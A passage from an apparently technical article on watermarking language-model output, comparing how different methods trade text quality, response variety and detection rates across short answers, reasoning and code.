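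### Other measurements of variety and detection

The results of Gloaguen and colleagues and Sander and colleagues also suggest that variety usually comes at the expense of text quality or detection.

Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, obtained variety with a smaller loss in detection. Their sampler works through a secret list of random numbers, as Kuditipudi and colleagues' does, but after each token it moves at random to one of the next two entries, so the number of possible paths doubles with every token. The typical p-value became slightly weaker, but the detection rate at 1% false positives did not fall. Detection took 8 seconds for a 256-token text, compared with 2,040 seconds for their own optimised version of the older method.

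*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* measured how far a fixed key shifts a model's average quality on a given prompt, using ten prompts with 1,000 responses each. The table shows the average shift in translation quality, in BLEU points, beside detection rates from separate tests on open-ended text.

| Watermark | Shift in quality per prompt | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
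| None, second set of responses | 0.12 | not applicable |
| STA-1 | 0.84 | 73.8% |
| MCmark, most detectable setting | 1.58 | 97.1% |
| EXP-Edit, Gumbel-max with a secret list | 2.41 | 72.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 2.53 | 97.3% |
| ITS-Edit, another sampler with a secret list | 5.07 | 48.3% |

All these methods are designed to be distortion-free, yet with a fixed key they all shift quality by more than chance would. The trade-off between quality and detectability varies by method. MCmark shifted quality less than SynthID-Text on all five measures in the study and was almost as easy to detect, while ITS-Edit did worse than both on translation and detection. Matching answers still have to be counted separately, because a key can make responses agree without changing their average quality.

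### What each party gains and loses

An application that samples repeatedly gains the most from exact independence and gives up nothing in return, since each response keeps its original distribution.

The remedies mostly hurt the person checking a text, because the detector misses more watermarked texts. With a history, this happens only for texts from requests for several responses, while a key pool weakens every check. Using more keys to tell users or purposes apart adds to the problem. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) gives an upper limit on false positives that rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text.

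A detector that searches parts of a document separately can recover some of the detection power lost when unmarked text dilutes the watermark. Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens inside Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document stopped working at about 4,000 tokens, but searching its parts still found the watermark at 12,000.

Computing time is a minor concern for the provider. On one processor thread, Guo and colleagues needed 1.45 milliseconds to check 250 tokens with one key, 2.17 with SOLO and 14.64 with ten keys. Checking a million such texts would take about 24 minutes, 36 minutes and 4 hours, respectively. SOLO also made generation 3.5% slower than unwatermarked sampling in their research code. The provider's larger concern is that an exact remedy lowers the detection rate it can report to regulators, while the customers who benefit may not know they had a problem.

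### Short answers, long reasoning and code

Leaving short factual answers unmarked is often the best remedy, since a one-word answer is too short for a watermark to be detected anyway. If a provider has to mark somewhat longer factual responses, a history works better than a key pool, especially in JSON, where a truly random opening fails.

A provider has more options when responses include long reasoning. On problems like those in GSM8K, GumbelSoft or an even mix of two keys is usually good enough. On harder problems, exact independence is the better choice and lowers detection relatively little. On MATH-500 in JSON, SOLO still detected 72% of responses, compared with 80% for the fixed key. SOLO is a good choice here if a provider expects its text to circulate unedited, but a simpler four-token history is about as good once people replace a tenth of the words.

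Code is the hardest case, and Guo and colleagues did not test it. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models watermark existing text by rephrasing it. Detection was strong for books, but most methods performed poorly on code. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) also found current methods inadequate for code, translation and summaries, where only a few outputs are acceptable. Their method, which marks whole sequences according to meaning, improved the F1 detection score by up to 28%.

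When people choose among programs by running tests, a history would keep the candidates independent, but the candidates share so much standard code that the program a user keeps might carry little of the mark. Separate keys avoid this dilution but require a stricter threshold on text whose mark is already hard to detect. If a provider only needs to verify outputs in its own records, it can avoid both problems by sampling without a mark and logging the seed for each candidate.
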